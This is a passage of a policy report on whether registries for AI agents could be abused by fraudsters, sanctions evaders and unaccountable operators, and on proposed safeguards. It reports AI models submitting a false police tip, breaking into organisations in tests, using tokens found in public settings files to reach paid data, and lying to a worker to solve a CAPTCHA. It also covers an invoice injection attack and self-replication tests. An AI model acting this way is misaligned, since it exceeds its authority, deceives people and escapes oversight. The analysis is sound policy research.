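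Unlike most certificate issuers in these cases, Lingo paid a penalty for its mistake, settling for $1 million after the FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024. According to Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M*, Lingo must verify each customer's identity and line of business against independent records, and it may give an A rating only when it supplied the caller's number itself.

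### Disconnecting 1,400 phone companies

The FCC also keeps the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which phone companies certify what they do to prevent illegal automated calls. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that phone companies may accept calls only from companies in the database. Removing a company from it effectively disconnects that company from the American phone network.

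The FCC removed 185 companies on 6 August 2025 and more than 1,200 others on 25 August. TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) puts this at about 13.7% of all certifications on file. Other phone companies had two business days to stop taking the removed companies' calls, and few identity systems can exclude so many participants so quickly.

The FCC took a long time to reach that point, however. The companies had missed a February 2024 deadline to update their filings, according to TLP's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). The FCC listed more than 2,400 companies with deficient filings in December 2024 and made the first removals eight months later.

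The FCC removed these companies for bad paperwork, without showing that each one had carried illegal calls. Some may have been careless or no longer in business, like the British companies whose directors were late to verify their identities. A company that carried robocalls but kept its filings up to date would have stayed in the database.

The number of removals also doesn't show whether Americans received fewer illegal calls. Measuring that would require comparing the number of robocalls before and after August 2025, the share that carried valid signatures, and the ratings they received. If most illegal calls already had an A rating, removing companies with incomplete forms would do little to reduce them. The Lingo case shows that some illegal calls had one, but not how many.

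### How the cases compare

| System | What was verified | Who bore the cost of a false entry? | How fast was it revoked? | Did abuse fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV web certificates | The company existed and the applicant controlled the domain | Nobody in Carroll's test; in a real fraud, the website's visitors | Months at Comodo, overnight at GoDaddy | Unknown, but browsers made the company's name less prominent |
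| Code-signing certificates | The publisher's identity, with further checks for EV | People and organisations whose computers were infected | Often never; issuers had revoked 17.6% of certificates that signed malware | No sign of a fall, but EV certificates became more expensive |
| Signed calls (Lingo) | Lingo did not check its customer's right to use the number | Voters, and later Lingo itself | Too late to stop the calls; the FCC proposed a fine after four months | One case cannot show this |
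| Robocall Mitigation Database | Phone companies certified their own precautions | People who received illegal calls | About 18 months after the missed deadline, then two business days | Removals alone do not show this |

### Do agent registries have the same weaknesses?

In 2018 a criminal could buy a domain with an EV web certificate from $349, while an EV code-signing certificate with a good SmartScreen reputation cost $1,599, according to Recorded Future's *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise*. Tougher checks on software publishers may explain some of the difference. Code-signing certificates may also have been more useful to criminals, because Windows automatically treated signed software as more trustworthy, while people barely noticed a company's name in their browser. Agent registries are more like code signing, because a merchant's software can accept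 a credential without a person checking it.

Abuse was also easier when the applicant paid the firm doing the check and that firm did not bear the losses. This was true of certificate issuers, and of Lingo until the FCC fined it. It could also be true of a company that sells agent registrations along with domains. A payment network has more reason to be careful if it has to handle the resulting disputes, but an enabler that earns money from each new customer may not.

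BaoLoader's makers relied on being able to replace a company and take the new one to an issuer that didn't know them. Agent operators could do the same, because companies are quick to form and a registry that doesn't ask who owns a company would have trouble recognising an operator who returned with a new one.

Revocation should work better for agents than for software, because a merchant can check an agent's credential before every order, whereas malware can carry the same signature for years. Once somebody has reported the agent, that check protects the next merchant, but it can't recover goods that have already shipped.

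The last condition is that an identity has to be worth more than it costs. Criminals paid thousands of dollars for a code-signing certificate because ransomware could bring in millions. Few agents in the open registries handle enough money to justify that expense, but the identity of an agent that can order goods on credit or move a company's money would be worth much more.

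## What would an agent identity add for fraudsters, sanctions evaders or unaccountable agents?

An agent identity would probably help fraudsters most, because more buyers now use software to choose whom to deal with, and that software can accept a credential without further checks. Sanctions evaders would gain less, because a shell company already hides its owner, and a registry that accepts the company only repeats the information in the company's papers. A registration could also keep an agent looking respectable after its company no longer exists, but the bigger problem is that the company may have no money to pay anyone it harms. No criminal is known to have used a registered agent in the cases from 2025 and 2026 described below.

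### Fifty customers, one fraudster

A shell company gives a fraudster a legal name, limited liability and a way to open a bank account. One fraudster can own fifty of them, but running them takes work, because somebody has to answer each company's emails and keep its statements consistent. AI agents can do that work without registering anywhere. A registry could add credentials that lead a merchant's software to treat one person as fifty approved customers.

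This matters most when the merchant gives credit. Suppose any newly approved business can owe up to $5,000. Fifty companies that never pay would cost the merchant $250,000, and no single order would look unusual. On the selling side, a buyer's agent might ask for five quotes and get all five from the same person. Fake reviews like those in the open registries would make the five sellers look better established.

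The fraudster still has to collect the goods or the money. Phones need a delivery address, and a seller who takes cards needs an account with a payment firm that does its own customer check. Some payment schemes, like the Visa pilot that Daly describes, also keep a person involved. Anyone who can see all fifty companies can easily spot that they share a warehouse or a bank account. A merchant who deals with only two of them has much less evidence, and companies selling digital goods don't need a warehouse.

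### When the shopper is software

In the closest real case, the customers were the ones using AI. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought it, its website went offline, and fraudsters put up copies of the site to catch customers still looking for it. According to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, a scam-checking service found in June that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers.

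These fraudsters needed only a web page that a chatbot would mistake for a shop, not an agent or a credential. If shopping assistants required sellers to be registered, the copied sites would need registration too, and a registry that checks only domains would accept them. The fraud would cost slightly more, but the sites that got through would look more trustworthy than they do now.

Registration could also protect buyers. RUSI imagines a small business whose agent pays routine invoices of less than £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. If the agent had required a signature from the supplier's registered agent before accepting new details, it would have refused the change, provided it already knew which registration was the supplier's.

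It is unclear who would bear the loss. British banks must refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but this customer had authorised the agent to pay invoices. Since October 2024, consumers, charities and very small businesses have also had a right to reimbursement when a fraudster tricks them into sending money. RUSI points out that the rules don't specify what happens when the fraudster tricks the customer's software instead. If neither rule applies, the bank loses nothing when an agent pays a fraudster, so it has less reason to check who the recipient is.

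The available statistics show that criminals are using AI more, but not that they are abusing agent registries. Reports to Britain's national fraud-reporting agency that identified AI as an enabler rose 370% in 2025–26. That figure includes only cases where somebody recognised the AI, and a percentage rise is hard to interpret without the starting number. Faridi (2026) reports in *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime* that TRM Labs scored the use of AI in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. TRM sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and its score is an index rather than a count of crimes.

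A fraudster also needs a way to start again after being exposed. *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), describes a company under sanctions for drug trafficking that reincorporated under a different name, with new owners on paper, and carried on with its business. A new company normally has no track record, which is a disadvantage where customers look for one. An agent identity could reduce that disadvantage if the new company can take over the old agent's entry and its history, or buy somebody else's.

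### How sanctions screening works

Banks and merchants usually screen customers by comparing their names with lists of sanctioned people and companies. The software allows for different spellings, and a person reviews the possible matches. The main US list is OFAC's. Americans must freeze the property of the people and companies on it, known as blocked persons, and may not deal with them. Screening catches a blocked person who trades under his own name, but not a company that isn't on the list.

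US law partly fills this gap with the 50 percent rule. If blocked persons together own 50% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, the company is blocked too, even if it isn't on any sanctions list. JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* notes that there is no comprehensive public register of these companies, and warns that name-screening software alone is inadequate. A firm has to find out who owns its customer and add up the blocked persons' stakes itself.

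Under OFAC's *Featured FAQs*, a blocked person's indirect holdings count when he holds them through a company at least half owned by blocked persons. Suppose he owns half of Company A, which owns half of Company B. Company A is blocked, so its stake in Company B counts in full and Company B is blocked too, even though his economic share of it is only a quarter.

An ownership register doesn't always supply the information that the rule needs. Many registers, including those in the EU, normally record owners of 25% or more:

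| Who owns the company | Does the 50 percent rule block it? | Would a register with a 25% threshold name a blocked person? |
|---|---|---|
| One blocked person with 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Three blocked persons with 20% each | Yes, because together they hold 60% | Not because of their shares |
| One blocked person with 49% | No | Yes |
| A nominee with 100%, acting for a blocked person | Not on paper, though the blocked person's interest remains blocked | No, it would name the nominee |

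The nominee gets past both methods. His name doesn't match any on the list, and because the shares are in his name, blocked persons' calculated ownership of the company is 0%. An agent registry wouldn't change either result, because at best it would confirm that the nominee is authorized to sign for the company.

OFAC doesn't accept paper ownership as a defence, because it looks at who really keeps an interest in the property. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the 50 percent rule as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the checks a firm should make. In December 2025 the private equity firm IPI Partners agreed to pay about $11.5 million over investments it had taken on behalf of the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. IPI had legal advice that the rule did not apply and written assurances that the investing company was not acting for anyone under sanctions, but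 OFAC found that senior executives knew the money was Kerimov's.

An agent's credential is a kind of written assurance, so it is unlikely to protect a firm that has other reasons to be suspicious. IPI's staff had such reasons because they had dealt with Kerimov and his representatives, but a merchant whose software approves an order from an unfamiliar company has no such knowledge.

OFAC's list of warning signs would not help that merchant much either. It includes sales at an odd price, transfers to relatives or to people with no relevant experience, and evasive answers. OFAC recommends checking for these signs when something suggests that a blocked person used to own the property. A company formed last month may have no former owner, and if one agent buys from another, there may be no person in the conversation to notice an evasive answer. Agents would make sanctions evasion easier mainly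 because fewer people would be paying attention, and that would be true with or without a registry.

A sanctions evader with an agent identity still has to move money. Payments in dollars often clear through an American bank, which makes them subject to US sanctions law and gives the bank a chance to stop them, though Deutsche Bank still cleared SP Trading's payment. OFAC has also started to pursue firms other than banks. Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* lists company-formation services among the "gatekeepers" in its current enforcement campaign.

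### Two North Korean companies in America

Reuters' *North Korean cyber spies created U.S. firms to dupe crypto developers* (April 2025) described two American companies that North Korean hackers had formed: Blocknovas LLC in New Mexico and Softglide LLC in New York. Silent Push, the American security firm that investigated them, attributed both to a subgroup of the Lazarus Group, which is part of North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. A third business, Angeloper Agency, did not appear to be registered in the US.

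The companies advertised jobs to cryptocurrency developers. During the fake interviews, the hackers tried to infect applicants' computers with malware that could steal their passwords and the contents of their wallets. Silent Push confirmed several victims, most of whom were reached through Blocknovas. The FBI seized that company's website.

Reuters examined the registration papers of Blocknovas and Softglide and could not find the people named in them. Blocknovas gave an address in South Carolina that looked like an empty lot on Google Maps. A small tax office in Buffalo seems to have registered Softglide. New Mexico's Secretary of State said that the Blocknovas filing complied with state law and used a registered agent, and that there was "no way our office would know its connection to North Korea".

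That reply fairly describes the law. New Mexico had no duty to check that the people existed, and their names would not have matched anyone on a sanctions list. If the hackers had owned the companies openly, the 50 percent rule would have blocked both, but nobody could apply it because the papers named invented people. The federal ownership database might not have helped, because the hackers could have given the same false names there.

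The Reuters account doesn't mention AI agents, and the scheme worked without them. With a registered agent, a recruiter could have contacted more developers and shown them a valid credential in the company's name. Whether the hackers could have obtained that credential depends on the registry. A domain-based registry would probably have accepted Blocknovas, which had a working website. GLEIF's live video check should have exposed invented signatories, so the hackers would have needed a real person to sign.

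Silent Push called this a rare example of North Korean hackers setting up legal companies in the United States. Such examples may be rare because investigators seldom discover the companies, or because hackers can usually do without them. North Korea also sends thousands of IT workers abroad to earn money for its weapons programme, and it has stolen cryptocurrency through ordinary hacking.

### When the company cannot pay

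Fraudsters and sanctions evaders hide from people looking for them. When an autonomous agent harms someone, the victim may easily find the company involved but still have nobody worth suing.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that the threat of a lawsuit gives such a defendant less reason to avoid causing harm, because it can't lose more than it has.

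Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a safety measure that costs $5,000 would cut the chance to 1%. The measure prevents $90,000 of expected harm, so it is plainly worth buying. But if the agent's company has only $10,000, it can lose no more than that, and the measure saves it:

(10% − 1%) × $10,000 = $900

The company would rather not spend $5,000 to save $900. It would need more than about $56,000 at risk for the measure to pay for itself. A company like this also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover claims it could never pay.

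None of this requires AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a New York taxi sued its owner, who had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that dividing the business this way did not by itself make the owner personally liable. Giving every agent its own company has the same effect. AI changes how many companies one person can keep busy, and perhaps whether the owner understands what each of them is doing.

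An agent can also keep operating after its company is dissolved. In Britain, Companies House can strike off a company that stops filing, and the company's property then normally passes to the Crown. But the agent's software runs for as long as somebody pays for the servers, and its entry in an open blockchain registry doesn't lapse, because the entry belongs to a wallet. A customer might see an agent with three years of history and not realise that the company behind it no longer exists. Someone with a claim usually has six years to ask a court to restore the company to the register. They could then sue the company, but it probably wouldn't have any money.

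If the company has sold the identity, the entry leads to its current holder, who may have had nothing to do with the harm. A dated history of transfers would let the victim work out who held the identity when the harm occurred, unless the seller had handed over the key without recording the transfer.

In ACAMS Today, Knobel argues that limited liability would be especially unfair for a company without humans, because it has no director or owner whom a court could hold personally liable for illegal acts, as courts sometimes do with ordinary companies. If a company has no money but does have a known owner, lawmakers can decide how far the owner's liability should go, and a registry that names the right person would make such a rule easier to enforce.

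### A false tip takes 81 days to trace

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, used a Philadelphia police website to report having seen a person "matching the description" near the scene of an unsolved murder. The website gave no description of the killer. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out.

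Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, after 81 days. (Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the day it shared the finding.) The police called the delay "unacceptable".

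The police did not know that anything was wrong until Anthropic contacted them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, they then searched the website's records, found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The 81 days therefore show how long an agent's act can go unnoticed, but not how hard it is to trace, because nobody had tried to trace it before then.

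Fortune also reported that Claude models broke into three organisations during security tests earlier in the year, and that two of the three hadn't noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*).

A registered identity could have shortened the delay in Philadelphia. If the model's request had carried a signature and the website had recorded it, the police could have contacted Anthropic the next morning. But they would have needed a reason to look at a message that their filter had rejected. Police also can't easily require identification on a tip line, because witnesses to a murder may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

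Anthropic was at fault, but it was unusually helpful. It kept records of what its model had done, reviewed them and published the result. A thin company might keep no records, or might have them and not come forward. If such a company had been responsible, a signature would have led the police only to its registry entry and perhaps to a nominee.

### Can an agent obtain its own accounts and computers?

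An agent with no owner needs somewhere to run and a way to pay for it. Cloud providers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges have some opportunity to ask who the customer is, so the question is whether the agent could get past them without human help.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, used a set of tasks to test many of the skills a model would need to copy itself and keep running. The best models of early 2025 could set up copies on rented cloud computers, but they struggled to pass customer checks and to build a lasting deployment. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the results are a better guide to what the obstacles are than to how well they would hold today.

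More recent evidence comes from accidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the police tip. In some of them, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Bot Mutiny reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. In another, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched the agency's database without paying.

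Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and the model didn't open an account or rent a computer in either of them. But they show that a model can use somebody else's access when it doesn't have its own. A customer check doesn't protect against that, because the model never applies to be a customer.

An agent could also get a person to help. Knobel mentions an earlier test in which an AI hired a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, and told the worker it was blind. But a person who passed a full identity check for an agent would leave a name in the records, so investigators would at least have a witness.

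Registries could make it easier for an agent to support itself if businesses accepted its credential instead of doing their own customer checks. An agent whose company passed a check years ago could then keep renting computers even if the company no longer exists. If cloud providers and banks keep doing their own checks, registration helps the agent little.

### Why registries might add little risk

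Criminals have so far done well without agent identities. North Korea's hackers used invented people and an empty lot, and the Russell & Bromley fraudsters only needed websites. Both methods take less money and effort than buying a company, finding a nominee and getting through a video call. Somebody who owns a shell company can already use it to open accounts, sign contracts and hide money, so on this view, adding an agent to the company would give them little extra help.

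Fraudsters who use fifty registered agents still need accounts to receive the proceeds, and banks and payment firms have checked their customers for decades. The realistic alternative to a weak registry is no registration, since agents are already shopping, filling in forms and sending emails without it. The Philadelphia police had nothing but a blank form, while even a careless registry would have recorded a key and a date.

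The 2025 and 2026 cases support the premise about cheaper tools well, but it describes conditions in which few merchants ask for an agent's credential. Cheap methods stop working on businesses that start to require one, and criminals may then pay for something better, as they did with code-signing certificates.

Banks will catch only some of the abuse that registries miss. They do stop some shell companies, and a bank account can usually be traced to a name. But a nominee's documents would have satisfied some of the banks in the field experiment. Some abuse also causes harm without a suspicious payment. A merchant who ships phones on credit loses them when the buyer never pays, and the false police tip involved no money.

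There is better support for the idea that bad records are useful. Alliance for Securing Democracy (2021), an American research group that studies foreign interference, describes at least several hundred companies on the British register that carried an identical signature. It supposedly belonged to a dentist in Belgium, who says it is a forgery. His name appeared on the register in at least seven spellings, which made the companies harder to find by searching, but the signature still connected them. One of the companies claimed to be dormant while laundering millions of euros a day.

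An agent registry could make connections like this much faster, because software can compare keys, payment details and registration times across every entry. An operator who reuses any of them reveals that his agents are connected. But records of this kind are better for linking fifty companies to each other than for identifying who owns them. The dentist's signature did not identify the people who forged it, and the companies had already moved the money.

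The same group's account of Scottish limited partnerships supports both sides. This form of business dates from 1890 and was little used until criminals adopted it for a scheme that moved $20 billion out of Russia between 2010 and 2014. More partnerships appeared in the following seven years than in the form's first century. They fell out of favour after Britain required them to report their owners in 2017, even though nobody verified the reports. So a weak disclosure rule can deter people. But money launderers had begun to move to other kinds of entity. Agent operators could similarly move to whichever registry requires the least information, if relying parties treat all registries alike.

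The argument also assumes that people will be as careful with a registered agent as with an unregistered one. The robocalls before the New Hampshire primary give reason to doubt this, because a false top rating made other phone companies less likely to block the calls. A merchant takes on hardly any new risk if he uses a registration only to record who ordered what, but if he ships $5,000 of phones on credit because the registration is valid, he could lose them to a customer he would otherwise have turned away.

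## What would prevent the abuse, and how could the checks be tested?

Registries would be hardest to abuse if they tied every agent to a verified person, counted the identities each person was responsible for, and suspended all of them when one proved fraudulent. A fraudster could still hire a new nominee for every company, but that costs more than reusing one. Requiring operators to post a bond that they forfeit after a fraud would raise the cost further. These measures work only if registrars carry out the checks. Researchers could test whether they do by applying as customers, as they did with incorporation services, but nobody appears to have published such a test of agent registries.

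### A company for AIs, owned by people

The most developed legal proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", from Arbel and colleagues. Humans would own an A-corp and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued.

The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to sub-agents. One might be allowed to spend up to $100 and another only to read network settings. The law would treat anything signed with a valid key as the company's own act, so the company could not escape a debt by blaming a rogue sub-agent.

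A national registry would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys. It could also publish the limits on each agent's authority, such as what it may trade, how much it may commit and until when. A merchant's software would check an order against the registry in a fraction of a second, and an order above the limit would fail, much as a card payment fails when it exceeds the card's limit.

An A-corp would have to disclose its owners from the start, unlike many American companies, and a sale would take effect only once the registry recorded it, as with land. But a merchant dealing with the A-corp would not normally learn the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop knows that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is.

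Owners would keep limited liability, so they would normally lose only what they had put into the company. Arbel and colleagues think this would encourage people to use A-corps, and they point out that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they underfund a company or use it for fraud. They would accept weaker protection for owners if experience showed it was needed.

### Would people register voluntarily?

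Arbel and colleagues expect some demand for A-corps without a legal requirement, since merchants want someone to sue if a deal goes wrong. They give four reasons why that demand would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. A dishonest agent can lie about its identity. Sometimes both sides want secrecy, as when a money launderer finds a willing business. And some businesses would rather not check, because checking costs money and nobody can blame them for what they didn't know.

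They therefore propose requiring agents that take economically significant actions to be registered and show their credentials, and requiring businesses to verify those credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version would apply only in areas such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a voluntary alternative from a workshop of 25 specialists that August. Each merchant would decide how much information to ask for, from none to the agent's full profile. The scheme would need no new law, could start sooner and would burden small users less. But it would do nothing about businesses that prefer not to know, and the behavior of banks and incorporation services in the field experiments suggests there would be many.

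An American bill introduced in July 2026 falls somewhere in between. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), S. 5051 would let people appoint an agent to deal with online platforms for them, and would create a registration framework for the firms that provide such agents. There are far fewer providers than agents, so a regulator could inspect them more easily. But the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, so a merchant with a registered customer might still have no enforceable contract.

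Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that most work on governing AI concerns what the rules should be, but that law must also provide ways to make and apply them. Registration of agents is one of Hadfield's three examples. SP Trading shows why the distinction matters, because New Zealand had a rule against false addresses and a working company register, but it was nobody's job to ask who had ordered the company.

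### The replies to objections

One objection to the A-corp is that penalties cannot deter software that feels neither fear nor pain. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties can deter an agent that merely behaves as if it had goals. It needs money and computing power to reach those goals, so it has reason to avoid losing either in a lawsuit.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well until its company had made it powerful, then harm people. Arbel and colleagues respond that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that a court can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They also expect other A-corps, which profit from a stable legal order, to resist any A-corp that threatened it.

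The third worry is that AIs would gradually take over the economy. They answer that somebody will get the profits from automation whatever the law says, that governments can tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and that people would still be able to vote.

The first two replies depend on the company having something to lose. A thin company doesn't, so the threat of confiscation does little to deter whoever runs it. Arbel and colleagues also promise to address "criminal evasion through identity-switching", the closest of their listed challenges to the shell-company problem, but they don't discuss it in their section of replies. The March 2026 version lists the same three objections.

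A footnote comes closer to addressing this problem by discussing whether AIs would form a new A-corp for every task. It argues that fees and capital would discourage this, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T wants its customers to know who they are dealing with, while a fraudster who needs to look like fifty separate businesses wants to hide it, and will pay for fifty companies if they earn more than they cost.

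### Could the owner be a nominee?

Yes. SP Trading's director was an identifiable human, so she could have owned an A-corp.

A nominee's work might even become easier. Somebody had to sign the charter papers for SP Trading's flight, but the owner of an A-corp only has to hand over the master key once, and the AI manager signs everything after that. Whoever instructs the manager or keeps a copy of the key runs the company, and never needs to contact the nominee again.

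The rule on recording sales would make hidden ownership slightly riskier. If an unrecorded transfer has no effect, the company legally belongs to the nominee, who could claim its money. But a hidden owner with the master key could empty the account before the nominee found out how much was in it.

If a victim sues and the court sets aside limited liability, the court could reach the nominee's own savings, which may be worth very little. The A-corp would still improve on a Delaware LLC, because an investigator would have a name to start from and could see what else that person owned. But the A-corp needs other measures to make nominees expensive.

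### When does a false identity pay?

A simple model helps to compare those measures. The profit from one false identity is:

gT − (f + k + b)

Here g is what the fraudster gains per day, T is the number of days until the registry revokes the identity, f is the cost of forming the company, k is the cost of passing the registry's checks, and b is any bond the fraudster forfeits. The figures below are invented, with g = $40, f = $200 and k = $100.

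| Case | Income | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked after 30 days, no bond | $1,200 | $300 | $900 |
| Revoked after 5 days, no bond | $200 | $300 | −$100 |
| Revoked after 30 days, $1,000 bond | $1,200 | $1,300 | −$100 |
| Revoked after 15 days, $300 bond | $600 | $600 | $0 |

A registry can therefore combine moderate measures. It doesn't need to catch everybody within a week if operators have some money at stake.

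The model leaves out the risk of prison and assumes that the money arrives steadily. That second assumption fits a scheme that collects small payments every day, but not a fraudster who takes $5,000 of phones on credit in one delivery. Revoking the identity the next morning recovers nothing, and after paying $300 in costs and losing a $1,000 bond, the fraudster still makes $3,700. A lower credit limit for new customers would do more to prevent this, as would the spending caps that Loosemore recommends.

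### Counting identities per person

The figure of $100 for checks assumes that every identity needs a new nominee. Suppose instead that one nominee passes the check once and then fronts for fifty companies. The cost per company falls to $100 ÷ 50 = $2. If the registry revokes each identity after five days, the loss per identity shrinks from $100 to $2, and a slightly cheaper incorporation service would turn it into a profit. (With a nominee as cheap as SP Trading's director, $100 may be too high even for a single use.)

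The obvious safeguard is principal binding, which links every agent to an accountable principal. If the principal is a company, the registry would have to identify the people behind it and count agents per person.

Counting each person's identities is most useful if the registry also suspends all of them when it catches one. Suppose investigators expose each identity at random, after 30 days on average. With fifty identities, the first exposure comes after about 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 days. If the registry then suspends the other 49, each has earned only $24 and cost $202.

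More generally, a nominee who fronts for n companies earns the fraudster:

$1,100 − $200n

Under one nominee, a single company makes $900, five make $100 in total, and six lose money. Reusing a nominee is no longer worthwhile, and honest people face no fixed limit on how many companies they may own. The fraudster does best by hiring a new nominee for each company. That restores the $900 profit per company but requires recruiting fifty people who can pass a check and keep quiet, any of whom could be traced.

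Plenty of honest people are linked to many companies, including accountants and anyone who follows Meow's advice to give each agent its own LLC. A mistaken suspension could stop all of their businesses, and the dispute over Ian Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" certificates shows that such mistakes happen. The registry could first pause new orders on credit and give the owner a day or two to respond.

Principal binding also fails if a person lends out their credential. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explicitly excludes cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules, as a nominee does.

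### Can a registry count people without exposing them?

Counting a person's agents requires keeping a list of them, which could make it easier to link that person's activities across services. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm that an agent is authorized to do something without necessarily learning who authorized it.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. A third-party registry would record the person or company behind each identifier, and a neutral party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through a legal process.

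The identifiers are "pairwise", which usually means that a person gets a different one for each service they deal with. This could solve much of the counting problem. If all of one person's agents showed a merchant the same identifier, the merchant would see that fifty apparent customers were one person, but two merchants could not track that person by comparing identifiers. For this to work, the registry would have to issue the identifier for the person rather than for each agent. The proposal also accepts any legal person as the principal, so a fraudster with fifty companies would get fifty identifiers unless the registry checked who was behind the companies.

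As Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge, even people who don't use agents may have to keep proving that they aren't software. Checks should therefore depend on what is at stake. A person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay for a coffee in cash, and an agent that compares prices could similarly stay anonymous.

### Bonds and insurance

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent an identifier. The next records who is responsible for the agent and what it may do, in return for legal protections. At the top level, the operator also posts a surety bond, which is money set aside to pay for harm, and adopts a contract for resolving disputes. Werbach expects the records to make an insurance market possible and hopes the system would then sustain itself without a government mandate.

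If a registry requires a $1,000 bond for each agent, an honest operator gets the money back and loses only the interest, which is $50 a year at 5%. A fraudster who forfeits the bond loses the whole sum, so a bond is better targeted than a $1,000 registration fee. But $1,000 is a lot for somebody who wants an agent to sell second-hand clothes, and a small business with fifty agents would have to post $50,000. Setting the bond according to how much credit the agent can take would be fairer.

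An insurer could post the money instead. *Insured Agents* (Hu, 2025) describes specialised insurers that put up a stake for an agent in return for a premium. To decide whether a claim is justified, they can inspect the agent's records inside secure hardware, which keeps the data private. Unlike most certificate issuers, these insurers would lose money if their checks failed.

Insurance can also undo the deterrent. If the insurer posts the $1,000 and charges a $50 premium, the fraudster loses only $50, and the profit in the model's first case is $850. To preserve the deterrent, the insurer would have to recover the rest from the operator or identify the operator beforehand. A nominee can prevent recovery, so the deterrent depends on identifying the operator beforehand.

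It is also unclear whether insurers want to cover AI agents. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that existing policies leave the risk from these agents largely unpriced, while insurers increasingly exclude it. A registry that required insurance nobody sold would keep people from registering.

In August 2026, Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson proposed a capital requirement for agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person. Such an agent has no owner to fine, so the rule would fall on the firms that sell it computing power or move its money. According to Broughel's summary of their essay, they compare such an agent to a ship with no flag, which ports may turn away.

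Cowen and Pearson concede that an agent with its own hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency could avoid the rule, so it would mostly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with". Broughel replies that the same is true of customer checks and shell companies, and that a rule is worth having if it improves behaviour at the margin. That is the right standard, but it makes the burden on honest users matter more, because a rule that stops few fraudsters is justified only if that burden is small.

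Broughel also suggests a small fee on each transaction, comparable to charging a penny per email. The fee would discourage someone from posting thousands of fake reviews, but someone who needs only fifty convincing fake customers would hardly notice it.

### Checking people in person and after a sale

In ACAMS Today, Knobel suggests suspending remote company formation until officials can reliably detect AI-generated video. A human, preferably a resident of the country, would go to a police station or bank in person, and a licensed professional might have to confirm the visit. The country would repeat the check whenever the company changed hands.

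The main benefit is that a nominee who has to appear for every company can't reuse one check, so the cost of checks no longer falls to $2. Fifty visits to the same police station might also raise suspicion.

Knobel accepts that an AI could hire a nominee to go in person, but argues that this would at least leave one human to hold liable. An in-person requirement would be hard on people who live far from an office or run a business in another country. EU law also obliges member states to let people form private limited companies online, so that law would have to change. Using a licensed professional is not guaranteed to prevent abuse either, as the cases collected by FATF and the Egmont Group showed.

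Checking a company again after each sale would stop a buyer from acquiring its agent's good record without scrutiny. But a buyer who keeps the old director has no reason to report the sale, so the registry would also need to check at unpredictable times. A registrar could phone the director and ask what the company sells and what its agent ordered last week. The call would test whether the director controls the company, which a passport can't show. An honest owner could usually answer in two minutes, but a nominee who knows nothing of the business would probably need coaching.

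Each call costs money, and many small-business owners would find it intrusive. Registries could require calls only for agents that buy on credit or handle other people's money.

### Making registrars answer for their checks

Registrars would take more care if they had to pay for their mistakes, as Lingo had to after it gave a top rating to calls it hadn't checked. Suppose a registrar earns $50 per registration and one registration in a hundred leads to a $10,000 loss. Full liability would cost the registrar $100 per registration on average, so it would have to check more carefully, raise its price or leave the business.

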